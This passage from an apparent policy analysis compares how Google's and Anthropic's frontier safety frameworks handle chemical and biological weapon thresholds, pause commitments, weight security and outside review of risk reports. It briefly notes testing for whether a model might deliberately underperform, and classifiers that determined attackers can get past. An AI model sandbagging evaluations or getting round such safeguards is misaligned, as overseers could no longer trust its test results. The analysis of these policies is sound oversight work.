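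There is a reasonable case for this, since an alert that every new model triggers is no longer useful as a warning. Earlier versions already let Google adjust the threshold, but only when fast progress had made the safety buffer too small. The new clause lets Google respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, with no duty to publish the old and new settings. Frontier Risk's review doesn't discuss this clause, although the clause affects Google's early-warning design more directly than most of the changes the review covers.

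### Why an alert is not a precautionary designation

Google's alert concerns the capabilities a model may develop, unlike a precautionary designation, which concerns the model as it is now. The safeguards that follow an alert depend on the response plan.

| | Google's alert | Anthropic's and OpenAI's designations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer believes | The model may reach the level before the next full test | The model may already be there |
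| What it must do | Analyse the risk and write a response plan | Apply the level's safeguards |
| How it can end | Google judges the model distant and moves the alert | Anthropic shows that a model is below the threshold; OpenAI leaves the label off the next model |

An alert can still bring in protections earlier, because it doesn't depend on serious doubt about the present model. Google says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The weakness is that Google's rules since September 2025 have no default for an inconclusive test. They cover an assessment that "indicates" that the model has reached a level and one that indicates that it has reached none. Anthropic's October 2024 rule covered the inconclusive case by treating the model as dangerous.

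Google comes closest to this reasoning in a footnote to version 3.1, which allows it to release a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full assessment, provided the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the level.

### What reaching the level requires

The first version of the framework was the most explicit about stopping and the least explicit about protection. If a model triggered the early warning before the safeguards were ready, Google would either put further development or deployment on hold or add protocols such as more precise tests. The second option let Google continue without a pause. Google described five grades of security and four of deployment safeguards, but had not yet decided which ones the biological levels needed.

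| If the safeguards are not ready | Security for the weights | Approval needed before |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2024:** hold work or add protocols | No grade assigned | Not assigned |
| **February 2025:** the plan "may involve" a hold | RAND level 2 | General public release |
| **September 2025:** no mention of pausing development | Level 2 | Any external release |
| **April 2026:** no mention of pausing development | Level 2+ | Any external release |

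Google's promise to pause work became optional in February 2025 and disappeared in September. The September revision requires deployment safeguards for external release but not for further development, which now requires only security for the model weights. The restriction on release became broader, however. A limited release to selected customers could have avoided a safety case review under the February text but requires one under the September text.

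The security levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organisation, that runs from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google justified the second-lowest level by arguing that people with few resources are unlikely to steal model weights. But it also acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging. Whoever steals the weights need not be the one who builds the weapon.

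Level 2+ partly addresses this objection by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Google says only that the measures "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and a response team on duty around the clock. Frontier Risk welcomed the change. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had done the opposite, excluding employees with access to the weights from the threats covered by its own standard.

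### How rivals enter the calculation

In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. Read literally, this let Google set aside any of its duties if other developers did not do the same. OpenAI's competitor clause, published two months later, at least requires a public acknowledgement.

In September, Google removed the sentence but added comparisons with rivals to its assessments of individual models, so the revision is less clearly a tightening than it looks. When Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it may consider that another public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. It may also judge its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

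The February text allowed Google to lower the recommended security level if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September text allowed this if comparable public models had weaker security, so the exception no longer requires some sign that those models are harmless. Google argues, with some reason, that one company's protection does little for society if others provide none. Even so, a careless competitor can now reduce what Google has to do once a model reaches the capability level, although it can't affect whether the model reaches it.

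### Who decides, and what happened to Gemini

In February 2025 Google named three internal councils that could review and approve the response to an alert. Since September it has referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a governance section, but Frontier Risk found that it had too little detail to show who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. In an update to its September article, Google explained that the new tracked levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. The article does not address these objections.

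The clearest published example of an alert prompting action comes from cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, including the CBRN one, but did cross an alert threshold for help with cyber attacks. Google then tested more often and brought its safeguards forward. Alerts are designed to prompt such responses, although Google had no duty to choose those measures.

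On September 30, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, as Arab News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google restricted access to prevent misuse by hackers, so the restriction is not evidence that the biological level had any effect, though Google also built the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked CBRN levels, and also covers testing by outsiders and whether the model might deliberately underperform.

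The report is 217 pages long but not easy to check. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noted that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". That phrase might not refer to biology, since Google defines its tracked level for stealth by what it cannot rule out. If the phrase does include the critical CBRN level, Google's framework leaves open whether Argon needs that level's safeguards.

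## Anthropic's February 2026 policy and the end of the pause commitment

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it was still promising, in version 2.2 of its policy, not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not contain that promise. Anthropic now commits itself to the biological protections it already has and mostly recommends stronger ones to the industry as a whole.

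OpenAI and Google had already given themselves room to relax their safeguards if a rival was careless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic instead changed its starting point. Its old policy started from demanding safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

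### One list for Anthropic and one for everybody

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers four dangers: existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), new chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. For each danger, Anthropic lists what it plans and expects to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

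| Threshold in February 2026 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **CB-1:** significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **CB-2:** significant help for, say, a moderately resourced team with expert backing, with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | Make a strong argument that covers well-funded, well-staffed attackers, probably with security at about RAND level 4 |

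At CB-1, Anthropic's plan and the recommendation nearly match. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but won't guarantee it because attackers adapt. Its plan against theft is stricter than the recommendation, which includes only precautions against opportunistic thieves.

At CB-2, RAND level 4 and ASL-3 differ widely. RAND level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, while ASL-3 does not cover states that target Anthropic. When a model crosses from CB-1 to CB-2, Anthropic must apply its safeguards to more topics but does not have to strengthen them.

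The "strong argument" standard replaces the lists of controls that Anthropic used to attach to each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and uses the ASL labels only for protections that already exist. The policy also no longer names its tests in advance, so a developer may choose its own evidence, but its argument must be convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that companies will disagree about what counts as convincing and thinks third parties should ultimately decide. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

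### Which models now count

The rewrite also changed the triggers, mostly in ways that are hard to classify as loosening or tightening. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thought they were likely to lead to a catastrophe. The lower threshold now covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", a condition absent from the 2024 wording, and no longer names 2023 as the baseline.

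The old upper threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. CB-2 is broader in that it can also cover a team with no state behind it, but narrower in that the weapon must be capable of a catastrophe far worse than past ones such as COVID-19. Anthropic changed the CB-2 definition again in May 2026.

The more important change is that Anthropic no longer has to treat a model as dangerous when it can't rule the danger out. The October 2024 rule requiring this brought in the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and Version 3.0 has no equivalent. Anthropic now promises only to discuss in its reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Losing the rule matters little for CB-1, since the protections are already in place, but it matters for CB-2, where uncertainty could last for years.

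### If a model reaches CB-2 before its safeguards are ready

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that gives an expert-backed team the kind of help described in CB-2. Its classifiers stop amateurs, but a determined team can get past them, and Anthropic doubts it could keep a state from stealing the weights.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections needed | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not defined | At least ASL-3, over more kinds of use |
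| If stronger protections aren't ready | Pause development and deployment | No duty to wait |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | Anthropic may cite rivals' risks to justify going ahead, but must explain the comparison |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |

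Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used its competitor clause. But nobody had written the ASL-4 standard, so Anthropic could have ended the pause by writing an easy one. Anthropic says in its announcement of the new policy that it considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic may release the model. It would extend its classifiers to the most likely routes to a new weapon and send policymakers its recommendations. If the model were significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, Anthropic would also have to publish how the model changes that report's analysis. The next full report would then have to state how much risk remains and whether Anthropic meets its own recommendation for the industry. The public would learn that the safeguards fell short, but possibly only after the release.

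Anthropic did keep a promise to delay development and deployment, but only in two cases:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

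Neither case depends on biology. A model is highly capable if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic mentions weapons development as one field where this would be dangerous, but for now it tests for this capability only in AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering a delay. Even for a highly capable model, if just one careless rival had a comparable system, the second promise would no longer apply, and the first probably wouldn't either.

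A third promise has no such condition. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Williams and Freund welcome this promise, and other companies could easily copy it, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything while it catches up.

### How firm the remaining commitments are

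A footnote describes the column containing Anthropic's own plan for CB-1 and CB-2 as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, although the plan looks like an unconditional minimum. The closest general rule is looser. Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy deviations, and it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

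Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even these commitments. In one such failure, contractor platforms ran without classifiers until April 2026. This rule required Anthropic to report the lapse, which it did that August.

### Risk Reports, roadmaps and outside reviewers

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models together, and any internal model that could pose significant extra risk. It must describe the threats, test results and safeguards, and state how much risk remains. Unlike a system card, which describes a single model at its release, a Risk Report must explain why Anthropic thinks it should carry on.

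Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, rates novel weapons highest of the four, at "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic judged that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced attackers make them. Anthropic was least sure about this danger but had the fewest protections aimed at it. Its summary lists only continued monitoring of the model's capabilities as a current safeguard, and mentions classifiers as a possibility for later.

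In the reports, Anthropic also applies a different test from the one in its old policy. It used to promise that risk would stay below an acceptable level, and now it asks whether the benefits justify the risk. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things. This is a serious argument, since Anthropic does safety research that a less careful company might not do. But Anthropic does the calculation itself and counts its own continued success as a benefit, and this test is easier to argue around than a limit on risk.

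Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. One ambitious goal, which would bear directly on biological safeguards, is for Anthropic's own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Within six weeks, Anthropic reported that it had met two less ambitious goals, which were to launch some security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention.

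Outside review is the most promising part of the new system but the least binding. A reviewer would receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were fair. The reviewer could not have a financial interest in Anthropic and would be free to criticise the company as long as it kept confidential details private. But Anthropic committed to outside review only for reports that cover highly capable models and are significantly redacted. A report on a model that had crossed only CB-2 would not require it.

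Anthropic says no organisation has an established practice of doing such reviews. It was already running pilots in February, and it hoped a firm future commitment would encourage reviewers to prepare. Williams and Freund reply that it could do more to help create such organisations, for instance by committing to work with them. They write that until then, Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

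### The case Anthropic made

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons that it says have to be taken together: it can't tell clearly when a model crosses a threshold, the political climate in the United States has turned against regulation, and one company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

Biology is its main example of the first problem. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such a study ends. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but inconclusive results do not provide that evidence.

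On the third problem, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest security standard, level 5, is "currently not possible". This argument is weaker for biology than it appears, because Anthropic recommends only about level 4 for CB-2. Level 4 may still be out of reach in practice, but a judgement about level 5 doesn't establish that.

The broader argument is the familiar one that a careful developer that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy in advance, so it never had to use the competitor clause it had written for this situation.

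Williams and Freund say that Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the rewrite. He published a long defence of it in a forum post the same day. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and was more enthusiastic about it than the announcement suggests. His best argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have badly hurt the company. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track.

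Any if-then commitment has this problem, because a harsher consequence creates a stronger temptation to decide that the condition hasn't been met. Instead of removing the consequence, Anthropic could have let an outside body judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people under pressure. Karnofsky would probably reply that no suitable body exists. He worried about giving a reviewer great influence over the company with little recourse if the reviewer was unreasonable. He also worried about conflicts of interest, since Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the work.

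He also argued that a pause would achieve little. A company that stopped alone without convincing evidence of danger would look alarmist, and he thought some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He objected to promising in advance that Anthropic would pause as soon as it came to believe its models were dangerous, because he expected it to believe this well before anybody else could be convinced. He did not rule out pausing later.

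Both sides rely on the ASL-3 protections as evidence. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on biological topics than they would otherwise have been. He attributes this mainly to everyone at the company knowing that it was a public goal with the leadership's support, and he expects the roadmap to have the same effect. But Anthropic built those protections under a rule that could also have delayed a release, so this one success can't show that a public goal alone would have been enough.

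### Whether the policy could always be amended

Karnofsky replied to the charge of a broken promise that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for that.

He is right about the procedure, although the warning was much narrower in 2023, before Anthropic had a competitor clause. But a promise that a company can amend still has some force until the company amends it. Before February 2026, if Anthropic had wanted to release an inadequately protected model above CBRN-4, it would have had to invoke its competitor clause or get the board to approve a weaker policy and publish it. Reporters and its own staff would have noticed either step. Now it can release the model under the existing policy. Karnofsky himself says changing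 the old text took a year of effort, which suggests the text was more than a formality.

Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause. In their view, it could therefore make a promise it wouldn't keep, include an escape clause that would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding, or openly admit that it wouldn't pause. They prefer the admission, and they value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company publishes in such a structured form.

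They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators. A report that concludes the risk is high and explains why Anthropic is going ahead will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They argue that if regulation is the only solution, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

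Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was less reassured. Anthropic can satisfy the policy with a "strong argument" and change it at any time, so he concluded that "the central principle is trust". He expected Anthropic to do roughly what it believes is right, and saw nothing in the policy likely to stop it. He thought the most important parts were the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board and the trust can block a big advance in capabilities.

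His conclusion follows for CB-2, where outsiders have no fixed standard to hold Anthropic to, but it is too strong for CB-1. Anthropic has named its existing classifiers as the minimum for CB-1, so a researcher who can show that later ones are easier to defeat has a specific complaint. Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection, but it did weaken its promises about protections it hadn't built yet, and for biology those are the protections that would matter for more capable models.

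### Two amendments in the spring

Anthropic revised the policy twice within ten weeks of publishing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, added that the listed cases for delay don't prevent Anthropic from holding back models in other circumstances, and that even then the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic accurately called this a clarification. A company can always stop work, whether or not its own policy says so, and a promise to consider a pause is much weaker than the old promise to make one.

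Two smaller edits slightly loosened the rules for Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic had promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each draft. In April, it promised to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, without saying that the reviewers would be separate from the authors. It also changed which internal models a report must cover. The February rule covered models that could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. The April rule compares them with any model in an earlier report instead, so a report can omit a dangerous internal model if Anthropic has already reported on a similar one.

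Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, by contrast strengthened oversight. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. Previously Anthropic had chosen reviewers in consultation with the board and the trust, and a report on a model above CB-2 had no route to mandatory review. Now the trust can request a review even if AI has not yet automated research. Anthropic's summary of the change uses the word "request", which leaves some doubt about whether the company could refuse. Still, this was the only policy change that spring to give anyone besides Anthropic's executives more power over its biological assessments.

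Neither amendment restored a commitment to pause. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), repeats Anthropic's own February plans for CB-1 and CB-2 word for word.

### What the Mythos Preview decision tested

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not offer it to the public because of concerns about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

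The biological sections of version 3.1 could not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, because at CB-1 and CB-2 they require only that it maintain protections. Cyber attack is not among the four dangers in the policy, and Anthropic had removed even its earlier references to cyber operations in February. The only remaining duty to delay applies to models that cross the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic is not known to have placed Mythos Preview above it.

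Defenders of the new policy can fairly point to this decision. Six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic held back a valuable product without being obliged to. Karnofsky had said a company with the right intentions would be free to do this. The decision also fits Mowshowitz's description, because it rested on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

But the case doesn't help much in comparing the old policy with the new one. Version 2.2 had no formal cyber threshold either, only a commitment to keep assessing cyber abilities, so Anthropic would have had the same freedom under both. A restricted release also burdens Anthropic less than a pause, because it could keep using the model and supplying it to partners. The biological equivalent would be a model above CB-2 that rivals were about to match and that Anthropic could not yet protect to the standard it recommends.

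## Anthropic's May 2026 redefinition of the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic redefined CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on May 26, 2026. It had not placed any model above the threshold by then. The new definition, in version 3.3 of its policy, came three months after the previous one. Anthropic's obligations at CB-2 stayed the same, so the change affects only which models reach the threshold.

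### Three wordings in fourteen months

Anthropic set its first upper threshold, CBRN-4, in March 2025, with moderately resourced state weapons programmes in mind. In the same revision, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2 eleven months later.

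| Wording | Who gets the help | How much help | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift to their development work | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| CB-2, February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical or biological, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
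| CB-2, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Stands in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from design to deployment | Chemical or biological, with potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

State programmes and teams with expert backing have their own scientists, so under the first two wordings a model could reach the threshold by making capable people faster or more likely to succeed. The team in the May 2026 wording has more money but less experience. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. To reach the threshold, the model has to supply the expertise that team lacks, which perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

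### "Revises" and "clarification"

Anthropic described the change in two ways within two days. On its policy page, it wrote that version 3.3 "revises our threshold" to more closely follow the threat it is worried about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, sets the old and new definitions side by side and calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold".

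If the May 2026 change only clarified the threshold, a finding that a model is below CB-2 means the same thing in May as it did in April. If the change revised the threshold, the April and May findings use different thresholds, and Anthropic would have to say how a new model does against both.

To support calling the change a "clarification", Anthropic argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That is probably true, but the same would be true of almost any change that made the threshold harder to reach. To establish that the meaning hadn't changed, Anthropic would also need to show that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one, which it did not claim.

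The weapons column is also evidence against calling the change a "clarification", because damage "far beyond" COVID-19 can't have meant damage comparable to COVID-19. This part of the change makes the threshold easier to reach, so Anthropic would have had nothing to hide if it had called it a revision.

### The barrier Anthropic has in mind

The new wording reflects Anthropic's view that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons today. On this view, a model becomes dangerous in a new way when it removes the need to recruit one of the few people who have that expertise. In the system card, Anthropic describes weapons development as a long process that depends on knowledge and skill, has many bottlenecks and often fails. It says it is interested in teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", and it measures a model's help against what such a team could do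 with the best AI models of 2023.

The redefinition makes the threshold more specific. The old wording relied on "significantly" and offered one type of team as an example. The new wording gives the team's approximate budget and training, a baseline year, the rough number of specialists and the stages of work that the model must cover. A researcher could use it to design a study that compares a team that has the model with a team that has hired a specialist, using a harmless stand-in project. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but the old wording didn't give enough detail to plan one.

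But Anthropic's account of the change gives no evidence that expertise is the main barrier, and if it isn't, the threshold is based on the wrong capability. A team might be able to manage without a world-leading specialist and still need years of work by ordinary trained biologists. A model that did most of that work would make an attack much more likely, but read literally, the definition wouldn't cover it, because the model wouldn't be replacing a specialist the team would otherwise have had to recruit.

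Such a model could also fall below the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Neither threshold covers help to trained people without elite expertise, much as OpenAI's High level stopped covering help to experts in 2025. These people already benefit from the models. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 may save "even experts" substantial time.

### Mowshowitz's objection

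Zvi Mowshowitz learned of version 3.3 from the system card and wished Anthropic had announced it more prominently. He argued that the new test is strictly harder to meet than the old one and therefore weakens the policy again. He thought the change was a "revision" rather than a "clarification."

Mowshowitz bluntly rejected the claim about the barrier. In his view, many obstacles protect the public in layers, so a model that removes several of the lesser ones can be dangerous even if the hardest remains. He presumed that a well-funded state would have some chance of success with only second-rank virologists. He also doubted that a model has to help throughout to matter, since a team may need help with only some stages.

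He objected more to how Anthropic presented the decision than to the decision itself. He thought the company had set the threshold too high but could see why someone might put it there. He also expected Anthropic to say so if a model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and he understood that Opus 4.8 had not.

### Is the new test strictly harder?

"Strictly harder" means that every model that meets the new wording also meets the old, and some models meet only the old.

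A hypothetical case supports the first claim. Suppose a project has four stages and a team has a 50% chance of completing each, so its chance of finishing is about 6%. A world-leading specialist would raise the chance at every stage to 90%, and the chance of finishing to about 66%. A model that raises the chance to 90% at three stages but doesn't help with the fourth would raise the chance of finishing to about 36%. That is nearly six times the team's original chance, so the model meets the old wording by giving significant help. It doesn't meet the new wording, because it can't replace the specialist at the fourth stage.

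A team that already employs a specialist is a second such case. A model that halves the time the team needs has significantly helped a threat actor, but it hasn't substituted for expertise the team lacked.

The second claim fails, because two of the changes lower the bar:

- **Severity.** Suppose a model can replace a specialist, but only for weapons on the scale of COVID-19. It meets the new wording. The old wording required the potential for far worse, so the model could miss it.
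- **Baseline.** The old wording gave no date for comparison, whereas the new one compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, rivals' models can no longer raise the bar.

Neither exception is likely to matter soon. A model that could do a leading specialist's work from design to deployment at one scale would probably also help significantly at a larger one. The baseline may matter more as rivals' models improve, but only for a model that can already replace a specialist. Models will almost certainly give expert teams significant help before they can replace the best people in the field, and in that period only the old wording would have covered them. Mowshowitz is therefore right about the practical effect, although the word "strictly" is wrong.

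### The findings on individual models

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview under the old wording and placed it below CB-2 because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. A team would hire a leading specialist for these abilities, so the limitations explain why the model couldn't replace such a person. They are weaker grounds for saying it couldn't significantly help, because a team with good judgement of its own can still use an assistant that lacks it.

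This partly supports Anthropic's claim about its intent, since the company seems to have applied something like the new test before writing it down. It also means the old findings were probably more lenient than the old wording.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new wording. Because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped trials with human participants and sessions with experts. For CB-2, it used two tests it had developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, based on unpublished data.

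In the first, a model studied a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predicted how well other sequences would work, and designed new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Typical (median) design | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
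| Prediction, best sequences only | −0.029 | 0.214 |

Opus 4.8 made better predictions than 90% of the people, but its designs did not beat the 75th percentile. Its predictions were close to useless among the best sequences, the ones a designer cares about most.

In the second test, models predicted which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. They did worse when Anthropic let them train on a public data set from a related virus. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models still struggle with strategy in loosely defined scientific work.

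Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, so a high score could not have shown that a model had reached CB-2 under either wording. The tests are better at showing that a model falls short of a good human designer, which is more relevant to whether it could replace a specialist than to whether it could help a team.

Opus 4.8 would probably also have stayed below the old threshold, since Mythos Preview did and was the stronger model on most measures. But if the finding on Mythos Preview was lenient, this conclusion is too. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people "with existing expertise". That uncertainty was central to the old threshold but hardly matters under the new wording.

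### Mythos 5 and the old wording

The change seems most likely to have altered the result for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2.

That sentence describes a model that meets most of the February definition, which included the wording "significantly help threat actors". But the February definition also required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, and it is unclear from the sentence what kind of weapon the uplift applies to, so Mythos 5 may or may not have crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to state the answer under both wordings in cases like this.

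gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that the difficulty of measuring these abilities biases findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The bias follows less from the May rewrite than from the February one, when Anthropic dropped its duty to treat inconclusive evidence as a reason for more protection.

In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic kept the two thresholds separate. It is now acting as though its models have crossed the lower one, according to a news report on Webull, but it did not say that they can replace the scarce experts. It took the same position on Mythos 5.1 and on Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September.

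Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for these later findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than those in the Opus 4.8 card. It also says Anthropic assesses whether models can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. If Anthropic considers acceleration, its practice is broader than its definition, though the definition does not oblige it to act on any acceleration it finds.

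### What reaching CB-2 would have required

Placing Mythos 5 at CB-2 would have added little to Anthropic's obligations. The company would have had to extend its existing protections to more topics and advise policymakers, but not to pause. gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, despite placing it below CB-2. If so, the finding made little difference to what users could get from the model.

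Anthropic has also been preparing for stronger attackers, though no finding has required it to. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met, ahead of schedule, its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic made this assessment itself, comparing an automated system it had built with the bounties it ran against its biological filters between April and September. The eventual aim was to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, which is close to the standard Anthropic recommends for CB-2.

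If Anthropic had found the threshold crossed, it would have had to say publicly whether it met the stricter standard that it recommends to the industry. Below the threshold, it can leave that question unanswered.

The May rewrite also left the CB-2 row slightly inconsistent. Under the recommendation, a developer should argue that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause the harm in question, which is close to the old trigger. But if a model makes attackers significantly more likely to succeed without replacing a specialist, the recommendation no longer applies. When it does apply, it covers more than before, because the harm now starts at the scale of COVID-19.

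Version 3.4 also leaves a gap for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must include such a model in a Risk Report if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research, but biological ability alone doesn't require inclusion until Anthropic releases the model publicly. Thieves and employees could still misuse an internal model, although far fewer people could reach it.

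### After version 3.3

Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the latest that Anthropic is known to have published, and it keeps the May definition of CB-2. Most of its changes concern the threshold for automated research and how Anthropic prepares its Risk Reports. One change affects scrutiny of all risks, including biological ones. Anthropic previously had to share the fully unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance, but now it must share it with at least 200 employees. Staff with regular clearance still get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic gave its growth as one reason, and some details may well be too sensitive for thousands of people, but fewer employees can now check a biological finding against the full evidence.

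Outside scrutiny has not compensated for the difference. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its new power to request an external review for the August Risk Report, and says the Trust should do so next time at the latest.

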